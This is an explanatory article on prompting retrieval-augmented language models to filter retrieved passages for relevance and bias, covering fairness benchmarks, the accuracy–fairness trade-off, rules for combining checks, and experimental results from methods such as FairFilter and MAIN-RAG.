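# Language models that screen retrieved passages for relevance and bias before answering: effects on accuracy and fairness

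## How a model answers from retrieved passages, and where a filter sits

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) answers questions with two programs. One searches a collection of text for material on the question, and the other, a large language model, uses what the search found to write the answer. Developers use RAG because a language model alone relies on what it learned in training, which may be out of date or thin on a specialist subject. They also use it because adding a document to the collection costs far less than retraining the model.

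The model also reads retrieved passages that are irrelevant or prejudiced, and the prejudice can end up in its answer. One remedy is to prompt the model to check each passage before answering and drop any that are irrelevant, biased or harmful. This appeals largely because it needs only a few lines of prompt and no training. Whether it makes answers fairer without making them less accurate depends on which passages the model drops, because a biased passage can also be relevant to the question.

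### From query to answer

A RAG system consists of a collection of documents D, a retriever, and a language model M that serves as the generator. Before users ask any questions, the developer cuts the documents into passages, usually of a few hundred words. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), who introduced a filter named FairFilter in *The Other Side of the Coin*, used passages of 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Each passage overlapped the next by 128 tokens to preserve context across the cuts.

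A user then types a question, the query q. The retriever scores every passage against the query and returns the k best, the set D′ = {d₁, …, dₖ}. The system joins these passages to the query in one long prompt, and the generator writes the answer a:

a = M(D′ ⊕ q)

The sign ⊕ means nothing more than placing one text after another. In most of the FairFilter experiments k was 3.

The two main kinds of retriever are keyword and dense. BM25, the standard keyword method, scores a passage by which of the query's words occur in it. A word counts for more if it is frequent in the passage and rare in the collection, so "computing" outweighs "the". BM25 needs no training, but it cannot match "women students" with "female undergraduates". Contriever is a dense retriever. It uses a neural network to turn the query and each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Passages whose embeddings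 are closest to that of the query score highest, even if they share no words with it.

Contriever's developers trained it without any labelled questions. The method builds matching pairs from a single document, and training raises the scores of matching pairs and lowers those of mismatched ones (*IR Models and the COVID-19 Pandemic*, 2023). *Unsupervised Dense Information Retrieval with Contrastive Learning* (Izacard, Caron and colleagues, 2021) reports that Contriever beat BM25 on 11 of the 15 datasets in BEIR, a standard test collection for search, measured by the share of relevant material that appeared in the top 100 results. It could also find English documents from Arabic queries, which word matching cannot do.

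The choice of k limits what a filter can do. *Unsupervised Dense Retrieval with Relevance-Aware Contrastive Pre-Training* (2023) reports Contriever's recall on Natural Questions, a widely used set of factual questions, as 47.3% for the top 5 passages, 67.8% for the top 20 and 80.6% for the top 100. With k at 3, a filter will therefore often start from a set that lacks the answer, and it cannot add what was not retrieved. A larger k makes the answer more likely to be in the set but also brings in more irrelevant passages.

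### Where the filter sits

Self-filtering adds a step between the retriever and the generator. The model that will write the answer first reads each passage beside the query and returns a verdict v, keep or drop. The passages it keeps form a smaller set D″, and the model answers from those:

D″ = {d in D′ : v(M, q, d) = keep}

a = M(D″ ⊕ q)

A filter can prompt a model to judge whether a passage helps answer the query (a relevance check) or whether it is stereotyped, discriminatory or otherwise harmful (a bias check). Some systems use both.

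If the model judges passages one at a time, it judges each without considering the others. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Relevance* that a passage may be redundant in one set but supply the missing step of an argument in another. D″ can also be empty, in which case the model answers from memory. A filter that dropped every passage would restore the accuracy and fairness the model had without retrieval. If the model was fairer without retrieval, this would make the filter look very successful. A sound test therefore compares the filtered system with both the unfiltered system and the model without retrieval.

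Other steps in the pipeline, such as reranking and summarising, do similar work to a filter. Reranking reorders the passages and then cuts the list. Hu, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *No Free Lunch*, retrieved ten items, had a separate model reorder them by relevance, and kept the top five. Such a cut keeps five passages even if all ten are worthless, whereas a self-filter can keep none. Summarising rewrites the passages, so it can in principle keep a statistic and remove the slur beside it, which a filter that only keeps or drops whole passages cannot do.

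Whoever cleans the collection must decide what to remove before knowing what users will ask, and a deleted document is unavailable for every question. Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, warn that filtering out biased documents to balance a collection could reduce the knowledge available to the system. Wu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Does RAG Introduce Unfairness in LLMs?*, use the term "judger" for a component that decides whether a query needs retrieval at all and does not assess passages.

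### Four passages on one question

An invented example shows what a filter has to tell apart. A user asks why few women took computing degrees in the 1990s, and the retriever returns four passages, all of them made up for the purpose:

- A statistical report counts degrees by sex and year, and shows how few girls had taken the school courses that universities required.
- An opinion page reprints the same figures and argues from them that women lack the mind for the subject.
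- A history quotes an old newspaper column claiming that girls have no head for machines, and refutes it. It describes how firms sold home computers as toys for boys, and names several women who had worked as programmers.
- A surveying manual explains a method of computing degrees of longitude.

BM25 could easily return the manual, which has two of the query's rarer words in it. A dense retriever probably would not.

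| Invented passage | Relevant (on topic) | Useful (improves the answer) | Biased (asserts a stereotype) | Only mentions a bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical report | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Opinion page | Yes | Only if no other passage has the figures | Yes | No |
| History | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Surveying manual | No | No | No | No |

The line between relevance and usefulness is an old one in library science; William Cooper drew it in 1971. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, turn it into a subtraction. The usefulness u of passage d is the model's accuracy with the passage minus its accuracy without any:

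u(d; M, q) = Acc(M(q, d)) − Acc(M(q, ∅))

A passage is useful if u is above zero. For that, the passage must be relevant, and the model must be unable to answer correctly without it but able to use it. A passage that helps one model may therefore do nothing for another. On a single question, where an answer is either right or wrong, u can be 1, 0 or −1, and it is −1 when the passage turns a correct answer into a wrong one. *Is Relevance Propagated from Retriever to Generator in RAG?* (2025) found a small positive correlation between relevance and usefulness.

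Under this definition, a passage gets credit only for making an answer correct, not for letting a reader check the source. An answer counts as correct if it contains a known string, which works far better for "in what year" questions than for "why" questions. Applying the definition also requires the right answer in advance, which isn't available when a real user asks a question, so a relevance check is the model's guess at whether a passage would meet it.

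To screen for bias, a filter has to distinguish asserting a stereotype, as the opinion page does, from repeating it to refute it, as the history does. Linguists call this the difference between use and mention, and software handles it badly. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) examines classifiers that flag text arguing against a harmful claim because the claim appears in it. The paper also cautions that writers can use quotation to hide what they really mean, so the fact that a passage only quotes a claim is good evidence, but not proof, that it doesn't endorse the claim.

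A perfect relevance check would drop only the manual. A perfect bias check would drop the opinion page, and the answer would lose little because the report has the same figures. But if k is 3 and the report ranks fourth, the opinion page is the only source of the figures, so correctly rejecting it as biased removes them from the answer. FairFilter has a rescue step for such cases, a second check that restores passages rejected as biased if they are critical to the answer. A cruder bias check that reacts to the phrase about girls and machines wherever it occurs would also delete the history. This is arguably the worst loss, because the user asked why and the history has the fullest explanation.

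### Three measures of fairness

Answer accuracy is the share of factual questions that the system answers correctly. Fairness is harder to define, and RAG researchers have used three quite different measures of it.

Stereotype agreement starts from CrowS-Pairs, a set of 1,508 sentence pairs that Nangia, Vania and colleagues (2020), in *CrowS-Pairs*, collected from crowdworkers in the United States. The two sentences in a pair differ only in the group they name. One reads "People who live in trailer parks are alcoholics", and its partner puts mansions in place of trailer parks. The pairs cover nine kinds of bias, among them race, gender, religion, age and disability. Nangia and colleagues compared how probable a model found each sentence, and on that measure the ideal score is 50%, no preference either way. Later researchers dropped the comparison. They show a chat model the stereotyped sentence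 alone, ask whether it agrees, and count:

stereotype agreement = statements the model agrees with ÷ statements shown

Here the ideal is zero, so results from the two versions are not comparable. The statements used also vary. The FairFilter experiments used 1,000, while *MultiTrust* (2024), a benchmark for models that handle images and text, kept 261 after excluding those judged weakly stereotyped. Some categories are very small. Disability has 36 of the FairFilter paper's 1,000 statements, so one changed answer moves the disability result by almost three percentage points.

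Agreement measures what a model will endorse when asked outright. A model that answered "No" to every sentence would get the best possible score, zero. The survey *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) notes that short, isolated sentences centred on the United States miss bias that depends on context. Zhang and colleagues took their fairness figures from the stereotyped statements and their accuracy figures from a separate set of factual questions. A more specific gap for filtering is that neither set was built around passages like the opinion page, which contain both evidence and prejudice.

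BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, tests inference instead of opinion. Parrish, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *BBQ*, wrote 325 templates that expand into 58,492 multiple-choice questions. In one, a girl and a boy stay behind after a maths class to talk to the teacher. Who is bad at maths? The story does not settle it, so the correct choice is "unknown". A second version adds the missing facts, and then one of the children is the correct answer. Each story also comes with the opposite question, who is good at maths. A biased answer names the girl as bad or the boy as good. For stories with the facts supplied, the score is

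s = 2 × (biased answers ÷ all answers other than "unknown") − 1

and for ambiguous stories the same expression is multiplied by the error rate:

s(ambiguous) = (1 − accuracy) × s

Scores range from −100% to 100%, and zero means no measured bias. If a model answers "unknown" to 60 of 100 ambiguous questions and gives the biased answer to 30 of the other 40, the biased share of those 40 answers is 30/40, or 0.75, which makes s 0.5. Multiplying s by the error rate of 0.4 gives a score of 0.2, or 20%.

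Parrish and colleagues warn that a bias score near zero does not show a model to be unbiased. On the ambiguous questions, a model that never chose "unknown" and guessed evenly between the children would score zero with every answer wrong. So would one that named the girl both times. Hu and colleagues found that Llama models looked fairer on BBQ than OpenAI's GPT-4o models while getting fewer than half the questions right. The smaller Llama also refused about a tenth of the questions even without retrieval, and the scoring treated refusals as unbiased. *Beyond Bias Scores* (2025) calls this problem vacuous neutrality and reports a measure of competence next to the bias score. BBQ is also not well suited to testing RAG. Retrieved passages can't show which of two imaginary children is bad at maths, so on the ambiguous questions the score mostly measures whether retrieved text leads the model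 to guess.

Group disparity ignores stereotypes altogether and counts who appears in the answers:

group disparity = P(group 1) − P(group 2)

The score is the share of answers that favour group 1 minus the share that favour group 2, so it lies between −1 and 1. Kim and colleagues asked questions that a man's name or a woman's name could answer equally well, such as a request for a famous athlete who had broken records. With women as group 1, a RAG system built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored −0.62. If every answer named one person, the system named about 81 men for every 19 women, though each name could be correct.

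The disparity score depends heavily on the question. Wu and colleagues asked systems which of two items, one from a female group and one from a male group, was relevant to a topic. A plain RAG system scored −0.02 when both items were relevant and 0.17, a tilt towards women, when neither was. The score also doesn't measure how an answer describes people, and it makes sense only where an even split is a reasonable target.

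The three measures count different things, so a system can pass one and fail another. A model may reject all 1,000 stereotyped statements and still name men four times out of five, for an agreement of zero and a disparity of −0.6. It may reject the claim that girls are bad at maths and then pick the girl when a story doesn't identify who is bad at maths. A filter can even move the measures in opposite directions. If a bias check drops both the opinion page and the history, the model no longer receives a stereotype it might have endorsed, but it also loses the names of the women programmers. If the user then asks for notable programmers of the period, the list may well be all male.

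## Theory: when removing biased passages must cost accuracy

A filter that drops a biased passage also removes any useful information in it. Many such passages would have added nothing to the answer, but when one would have made the answer more accurate, the developer has to decide how much accuracy to trade for fairness.

### The decision for one passage

Suppose the model can put probabilities on its two verdicts. Let p_u be the probability that a passage is useful and p_b the probability that it is biased. The gain G is how much a useful passage raises the chance of a correct answer. The harm H is how much a biased passage raises the chance of a prejudiced answer. The weight w is the number of correct answers one would give up to prevent one prejudiced answer. The filter should keep the passage if

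p_u × G > w × p_b × H

The opinion page from the invented example about women in computing reprints real figures and draws a prejudiced conclusion from them. If p_u is 0.7, G is 0.3, p_b is 0.9 and H is 0.2, the left side is 0.21 and the right side is 0.18 × w. The filter keeps the page when w is 1 and drops it when w is 2, and the decision changes at a w of about 1.17. Experiments can estimate G and H, and a better judge gives better probabilities, but w is a value judgement.

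G must be a net figure because retrieved text can mislead as well as inform. *A Theory for Token-Level Harmonization in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024) models the effect of retrieved text on each generated token as a benefit minus a detriment.

The keep-or-drop rule is a special case of a result about choosing people. Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, asked how a classifier should pick job candidates if it must be accurate and must also limit discrimination by some sensitive feature, such as race. They proved that the best policy is to select candidate x if

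η(x) − c > λ × (η̄(x) − c̄)

Here η(x) is the probability that the candidate is suitable, and η̄(x) is the probability that the candidate has the sensitive feature. λ is the weight on fairness, and c and c̄ are thresholds that reflect how serious each kind of mistake is. When both thresholds are zero and λ is w × H ÷ G, the formula becomes the keep-or-drop rule. A filter with c above zero would also drop harmless passages that are unlikely to help, such as the surveying manual.

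Menon and Williamson suggest estimating the two probabilities separately and then combining them, so that changing the weight doesn't require retraining. A filter could work the same way, but a prompt that asks only for yes or no discards the probabilities required by the rule.

### Where the conflict is forced

Suppose the retriever returns ten passages. Four are useful and three are biased, including one that is both. That leaves three that are useful and unbiased, two that are biased and useless, and four that are neither useful nor biased. A judge that never errs can drop the two biased, useless passages without losing evidence. It faces a tradeoff only on the passage that is both, because dropping it loses evidence and keeping it retains bias. If no passage were both, a perfect judge could remove all the bias without losing any useful evidence.

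Menon and Williamson prove a more general version of this. They define a fairness frontier, the smallest loss of accuracy that a given level of fairness requires. The loss is zero up to some level, because the most accurate classifier is already fair to a degree. Beyond that level, each decision reversed to meet the fairness requirement adds a loss equal to the distance between η(x) and c, so reversing a borderline decision reduces accuracy less than reversing a clear one. Each further step towards fairness reduces accuracy by at least as much as the one before.

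They stress that this trade-off comes from the problem, not the technique. That seems right for a filter that can only keep or drop whole passages, because no prompt can make it drop the opinion page and keep that page's figures.

The frontier results apply only partly to filtering passages. In hiring, a decision is fair if it is unrelated to the sensitive feature, so a coin toss counts as perfectly fair. Menon and Williamson adjust their measure so that a classifier cannot score well by rejecting everyone who has the feature, but a bias filter is supposed to reject every biased passage. A strong link between suitability and the sensitive feature is a problem for an employer in either direction, whereas a filter loses accuracy only if the biased passages tend to be the useful ones, and benefits if they are mostly useless.

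### How a passage's value depends on the others

The theory also scores each decision separately, but a passage's value depends on which other passages the filter keeps. If the filter also keeps the statistical report, which has the same figures, the opinion page's gain might fall from 0.3 to 0.05. The left side of the rule then drops to 0.035, so the filter should reject the page at any weight above about 0.2. Adding a second, fair source for the same facts therefore removes most of the conflict between accuracy and fairness, which judging the opinion page more accurately cannot do.

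Deng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Guided Context Selection for Effective Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, build this into the definition of value. Instead of comparing one passage with none, they compare the full set with and without it:

φ(d) = v(D′) − v(D′ without d)

where v scores the resulting answer. About 80% of the passages in their training data had a value close to zero. Their method keeps only passages with a positive value. Calculating φ exactly takes the right answer and a separate run of the generator for each passage, so they trained a small model to predict it. They report an average improvement of 15% over the leading alternatives across eight tasks.

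Measuring a passage's value by leaving it out can mislead when passages overlap. If the report and the opinion page contain the same figures, removing either one changes nothing, so both score zero, and a filter that drops zero-value passages loses the figures. Deng and colleagues avoid this by removing duplicates first, though which copy remains matters a good deal for fairness. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) applies the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages what a document adds over every possible subset of the others. If the figures are worth 0.3, each of the two passages gets 0.15. *SpectRAG* (2026) instead chooses the whole set jointly, which is meant to avoid duplicates and keep passages that are useful only together.

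### Three ways of combining two verdicts

A filter that has a yes-or-no bias check and a yes-or-no relevance check can combine them in three ways:

- Keep if fair, ignoring relevance.
- Keep if fair and relevant.
- Keep if fair or relevant. This is the rescue rule. In FairFilter, Zhang and colleagues run the second check only on passages that failed the first, which comes to the same thing.

In the example of ten passages, a perfect judge using either of the first two rules keeps three useful passages and no biased ones. With the rescue rule, it keeps all four useful passages, one of which is biased.

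Now let the checks make mistakes. Say the bias check flags 80% of biased passages and, wrongly, 20% of fair ones. The relevance check accepts 90% of useful passages and, wrongly, 10% of useless ones. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of keeping each kind of passage is a matter of multiplication:

| Kind of passage | Number | Keep if fair | Keep if fair and relevant | Keep if fair or relevant |
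|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful and fair | 3 | 0.8 | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | 1 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.98 |
| Useful and biased | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | 1 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.92 |
| Useless and biased | 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28 |
| Useless and fair | 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | 1 − 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.82 |

Multiplying each chance by the number of passages it applies to, then adding the results, gives the expected totals. Under the rescue rule, for example, the expected total is 3 × 0.98 + 1 × 0.92 = 3.86 useful passages and 1 × 0.92 + 2 × 0.28 = 1.48 biased ones.

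| Rule | Useful kept, perfect judge | Biased kept, perfect judge | Useful kept, with errors | Biased kept, with errors | All passages kept, with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep if fair | 3 | 0 | 2.6 | 0.6 | 6.2 |
| Keep if fair and relevant | 3 | 0 | 2.34 | 0.22 | 2.7 |
| Keep if fair or relevant | 4 | 1 | 3.86 | 1.48 | 7.7 |

The bias check alone loses 1.4 useful passages on average. Of these, 0.6 are fair passages flagged by mistake, a loss that no trade-off between accuracy and fairness requires. The rescue step recovers 1.26 of the 1.4 but also readmits 0.88 biased passages. Most of that 0.88 comes from the one biased passage that is also useful, so the step largely works as intended. However, it removes no useless passages that pass the bias check, because those never face the relevance check, and 3.28 of the four fair but useless passages stay in.

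The best rule depends on how many useful passages one would give up to keep out one biased passage. Moving from the rescue rule to "keep if fair and relevant" loses 1.52 useful passages and removes 1.26 biased ones, or about 1.2 useful passages lost for each biased one removed. The rescue rule is better for anyone who would give up fewer than that. With these error rates, "keep if fair" is never the best choice. Moving to it from the rescue rule loses 1.4 useful passages for each biased one removed, and anyone who accepts that should also accept adding the relevance requirement, which loses only 0.7 for each additional biased one removed.

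### Why one model's mistakes go together

Errors are unlikely to be independent when the same model judges both relevance and bias. If it misses the sarcasm in a passage, or lacks the background knowledge to interpret the passage, both judgments may be wrong. A general impression of the passage can also influence both, which psychologists call a halo effect.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured the halo effect in essay grading as the correlation between a model's marks for different qualities beyond what the essays themselves explain. Across six cheaper models, the median was 0.31 when one call produced all the marks and 0.16 when each mark had its own call. Human judges may be no better, since no model showed more halo than the worse of two trained raters on the same essays. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has its models judge one criterion at a time to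 reduce the halo effect. FairFilter's use of two separate prompts should weaken it too, but won't stop the model from misreading the same passage in both.

Doctors face the same problem when they combine two diagnostic tests, and *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* describes the same "and" and "or" rules. The formulas in *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of a disease of sheep, add a covariance term for tests whose errors are related:

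P(both checks err) = e₁ × e₂ + covariance

The rescue rule loses a useful, fair passage only if both checks are wrong about it. With e₁ at 0.2 and e₂ at 0.1, the chance of this is 0.02 if the errors are independent. If every relevance miss falls on a passage that the bias check has wrongly flagged, the chance rises to 0.1, and the rescue step saves only half of the wrongly flagged passages instead of 90%. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* describes the general pattern that a second test catches fewer of the cases the first missed when the two tests tend to agree.

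If the verdicts overlap as much as possible for every kind of passage, the rescue rule keeps 3.6 useful passages and 1.3 biased ones, while "keep if fair and relevant" keeps 2.6 useful and 0.4 biased. The two rules' results become more similar because a second check that mostly agrees with the first adds little.

A passage's vocabulary can also cause errors with opposite effects. For example, a passage about girls and machines may look both biased and relevant to a question about women in computing. When such errors coincide as often as possible, the rescue rule keeps all four useful passages and 1.6 biased ones. In this example, dependence between the errors changes the totals by less than 0.3 of a passage, so the choice of rule matters more.

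### Fair parts and unfair systems

A filter can be unfair as a whole even if each of its checks passes a fairness test. Dwork and Ilvento proved this for decisions about people in *Fairness Under Composition* (2018). Under their main definition, a decision is fair if it treats similar people similarly, meaning that any two people's chances of success differ by no more than the distance between them on a scale suited to the task.

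Their first theorem concerns competing tasks. For example, an employer and a grocer might bid for one advertising slot, with the grocer winning whenever both bid. The employer bids for each of two equally qualified people with probability 0.8. The grocer bids for the first person with probability 0.5 and for the second with probability 0.1, which is fair if the two people's shopping habits differ enough. The first person then sees the job advertisement with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40, and the second with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Passages compete similarly for a limited number of places in a prompt.

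The second theorem applies to the rescue rule because it covers people who need only one success out of several attempts. Two students who differ by 0.1 in ability apply to the same two colleges, and each college admits them with probabilities 0.3 and 0.2. Their chances of at least one offer are 0.51 and 0.36, a gap of 0.15, which exceeds the 0.1 that fairness allows. If the probabilities were 0.6 and 0.5, the gap would be 0.09. Dwork and Ilvento prove that adding another fair decision preserves fairness if everyone already has at least an even chance of success and the new decision also gives everyone at least an even chance. A relevance check that accepts one in ten useless passages is far from meeting that condition.

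They give a similar example for groups. Everyone in one group has a 75% chance of success at each attempt. In the other group, half are certain to succeed and half have a 50% chance, so the average is also 75%. After two attempts, 93.75% of the first group have succeeded at least once, against 87.5% of the second. Suppose the groups are passages about women and passages about men, and the attempts are the checks for fairness and relevance. Each check passes both groups at the same rate, but more of the first group pass at least one check, while more of the second pass both (62.5% against 56.25%).

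These theorems show that some fair parts form an unfair system when combined, while others form a fair one. Dwork and Ilvento also build fair systems from parts that look unfair. Their work concerns fairness to people, whereas a bias check rates text, and a passage rated fair is merely free of prejudice. Their advice on testing still applies, so scores for the separate checks cannot establish that the answers are fair.

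Systems built from several language models behave like this. *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems* (2025) tested groups of three models that made joint decisions on census data about income. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mistral Nemo each had a bias score of 0.115 or lower alone, but scored above 0.13 together. Another trio was less biased than any of its members. *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also found shifts in bias, across three pipelines, that the models' separate behaviour did not explain. None of these systems filtered passages, so the size of the effect in RAG is unknown.

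### The argument that small models cannot filter noise

All of this assumes that a model can judge relevance reasonably well. In *Tackling the Inherent Difficulty of Noise Filtering in RAG*, Liu, Lin and Liu (2026) argue that small models cannot, because they have few attention layers. Attention compares tokens two at a time. In their example, "Alice and Bob are running, Bob is exhausted. How does Bob feel?", a model has to connect "exhausted" with both "Bob" and "feel" to see that it matters. That takes at least three tokens, so the model must build up the connection over several layers.

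If the argument held, it would also apply to bias checks, because distinguishing a stereotype the writer refutes from one the writer endorses requires connecting a group, a trait and the writer's attitude.

The mathematics behind it is weaker than Liu and colleagues suggest. They rely on *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2023), which studies an artificial task. Given a list of N numbers, the model must decide for each number whether two others in the list bring the sum to zero in modular arithmetic. Sanford and colleagues proved that a single attention layer cannot do this unless its size grows as a power of N, though it can easily find matching pairs. *Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers* (2025) proves a similar limit, again for one layer. For models with many layers, which include all the language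 models in use, Sanford and colleagues offer only a conjecture. They also show that the task becomes easy when the matching numbers sit close together, as the three words in "Bob is exhausted" do, or carry hints, and they suspect that language is mostly like this.

Liu and colleagues direct the argument mainly at small retrievers and rerankers. They say that an 8-billion-parameter Llama, with 32 layers, should in theory be large enough. If anything, the argument favours self-filtering, which moves the judging from a small retriever to a larger generator. It doesn't settle whether a one-billion-parameter generator is large enough.

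Liu and colleagues also argue that fine-tuning a model to ignore noise disturbs its attention to relevant text. Judging by their own results, this seems to matter little in practice. They gave the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 the correct passages mixed with three distracting ones. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its average score from 50.2% to 72.0%, and their redesigned attention added only about two more points.

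Their most useful result for anyone writing a filter prompt is that models answer more accurately when the question comes before the passage. Models process text from left to right, so a question placed last can't affect how they process the passage. Putting the question first raised accuracy on Natural Questions from 56.3% to 61.2% for GPT-4o and from 46.7% to 52.4% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama. It helped in 27 of 30 comparisons across six models and five datasets. These results measure the accuracy of answers, not of relevance judgments, but a filter prompt can easily use the same order, and FairFilter's prompts already do.

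## Experiments on relevance checks: prompts, scores and answer accuracy

The theory above used invented error rates. Experiments on relevance checks instead measure how answer accuracy changes when a system drops the passages it judges unhelpful. They don't measure fairness, but they are relevant to FairFilter because its rescue step is a relevance check. That step can't help if models can't recognise useful passages.

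### Six ways to ask

Developers have several ways of getting a relevance verdict from a language model. The prompts in this table are paraphrases.

| Form of check | Prompt | When the system keeps the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no verdict | Does this passage help to answer the question? Reply yes or no. | The reply is yes |
| Graded scale | Rate this passage from 0 (off topic) to 3 (answers the question in full). | The grade is 2 or 3 |
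| Notes first | Write down any facts in the passage that bear on the question. Then decide whether it helps. | The verdict after the notes is yes |
| Probability score | The same prompt as for a yes/no verdict | "Yes" is likelier than "No" by a set margin |
| Vote | The same prompt, put to the model several times or in several wordings | Most replies are yes |
| Trained self-critique | No prompt; training has taught the model to mark each passage as relevant or irrelevant | The mark is "relevant" |

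A yes/no verdict takes the least computation, but it doesn't distinguish a passage that barely helps from one that fully answers the question. The 0 to 3 scale, familiar from TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations in which people grade passages by hand, lets a developer change the cut-off without rewriting the prompt. Notes make the model look for evidence before it decides and leave a record that people can check, but they require a longer reply for every passage.

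The probability score gives more detail than the one-word reply alone. A "Yes" with a probability of 0.95 and a "Yes" with a probability of 0.55 are the same verdict but have very different scores. To calculate the score, the developer needs access to the model's token probabilities, which not every commercial supplier provides.

Voting helps only if the calls make different mistakes. If each of three calls is wrong 20% of the time, independently, the majority is wrong about 10% of the time (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104). Three calls to one model with the same prompt will often make the same mistake, in which case voting triples the number of calls and changes little.

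### The early methods

*Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context* (Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues, 2023) begins with an error by the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. The model could name the actor who plays Jason on the soap opera *General Hospital* on its own, but it answered incorrectly after reading a passage about Jason Gerhardt, an actor known for playing a character called Cooper.

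In their remedy, the language model answers twice, once with the passage and once without. A much smaller model then estimates the probability that the passage entails the question and answer, meaning that they follow from it. If the probability is at least 0.5, the system uses the answer based on the passage. Otherwise, it uses the answer produced without it.

Yoran and colleagues tested the back-off on up to 500 questions from each of five sets. Without it, the top Google result improved answers on three sets and made them worse on two, which had questions such as whether Arnold Schwarzenegger could deadlift an adult black rhinoceros. Passages retrieved for other questions lowered performance by more than 10 points on average. With the back-off, retrieval no longer made answers worse on any of the five sets, but its gains were smaller because the filter also threw out relevant passages.

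They then read cases where the entailment score was low even though the passage had led to a correct answer. In about half of them, the entailment model was wrong. In at least a third of the rest, the passage didn't state the answer, and the language model seems to have combined the passage with information from its training. Even an error-free check for whether a passage contains the answer will discard passages like these.

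Fine-tuning worked better than the back-off where Yoran and colleagues could compare the two. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, fine-tuned on 1,000 questions with a mix of good and bad passages, scored 45.7% on Natural Questions, while the best version of the 70-billion-parameter model without fine-tuning scored 42.4%.

Three other methods soon followed. Self-RAG (2023) is the trained self-critique in the table. GPT-4 labeled training examples, from which a smaller model learned to decide when to retrieve, and to mark whether a passage is relevant and whether it supports the answer. Chain-of-Note (2023) has the model write a short note on each passage before answering. If the notes show that no passage is relevant, the model should answer from memory or respond that the answer is unknown. Corrective RAG (2024) uses a small trained evaluator to rate the retrieved results as correct, incorrect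 or ambiguous. If the rating is "incorrect", the system searches the web instead.

*SKILL-RAG* (Isoda, 2026) compared Self-RAG and Corrective RAG with plain RAG, using two generators and four question sets. Self-RAG scored higher than plain RAG in all eight comparisons, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. Corrective RAG gained up to 1.5 points on three of the sets but lost 0.5 points with one generator and 0.8 with the other on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite answers based on common misconceptions.

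### How MAIN-RAG scores passages

Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *MAIN-RAG*, describe a filter that needs no training. It uses three "agents", which by default are the same language model with different instructions:

1. The predictor answers the question from each passage separately.
2. The judge reads each passage with the question and the predictor's answer, and replies "Yes" or "No". A "Yes" requires that the passage gives specific information for answering the question and that the answer comes directly from the passage.
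3. The final predictor answers the question from the passages that remain, with the highest-scoring passage first.

The judge's score for passage d is the difference between two log probabilities:

r(d) = log P("Yes") − log P("No")

A score of zero means that the two replies are equally likely. The system keeps a passage if its score is at least τ, a threshold that it calculates afresh for each question:

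τ = average score − n × standard deviation

By default n is zero, which makes the threshold the plain average. Chang and colleagues chose this default after looking at scores from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Relevant passages mostly had similar, high scores, while the scores of irrelevant ones varied widely.

Here is how the rule might treat the four invented passages about women in computing, if "Yes" and "No" are the only possible replies:

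| Invented passage | P("Yes") | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical report | 0.95 | 2.9 |
| History | 0.90 | 2.2 |
| Opinion page | 0.70 | 0.8 |
| Surveying manual | 0.02 | −3.9 |

The average is 0.5, so the system drops the manual and keeps the other three. If the retriever had found a good encyclopedia article scoring 3.5 instead of the manual, the average would rise to 2.4. The system would then drop both the history and the opinion page, even though the history's score is the same as before. Setting n to 0.5 would lower the threshold to about 1.9, and the system would keep the history.

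As the example shows, any threshold set at the average score tends to drop some passages even when all of them are good. It also always keeps at least one, because the highest score can't be below the average, so the system never answers from memory alone when every retrieved passage is worthless. But the threshold works even when scores vary widely between questions. In the cases that Chang and colleagues print, the average ranges from 16.1, for a question about which US state New Haven is in, to −18.3, for one about what Arthur Wynne invented (the crossword). The system answered both questions correctly.

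The main result is an accuracy gain of 2 to 11% on four question sets: TriviaQA (trivia), PopQA (obscure people and places), ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science) and ASQA (questions that need longer answers). The retriever supplied up to 20 passages per question.

| Question set | Generator | No retrieval | Plain RAG | MAIN-RAG | Gain over plain RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Mistral 7B | 54.8 | 69.4 | 71.0 | 1.6 |
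| PopQA | Mistral 7B | 26.2 | 55.5 | 58.9 | 3.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | Mistral 7B | 55.5 | 57.1 | 58.9 | 1.8 |
| ASQA | Mistral 7B | 11.2 | 32.4 | 35.7 | 3.3 |
| TriviaQA | Llama 3 8B | 68.4 | 73.1 | 74.1 | 1.0 |
| PopQA | Llama 3 8B | 29.2 | 61.8 | 64.0 | 2.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | Llama 3 8B | 58.8 | 55.6 | 61.9 | 6.3 |
| ASQA | Llama 3 8B | 19.4 | 37.1 | 39.2 | 2.1 |

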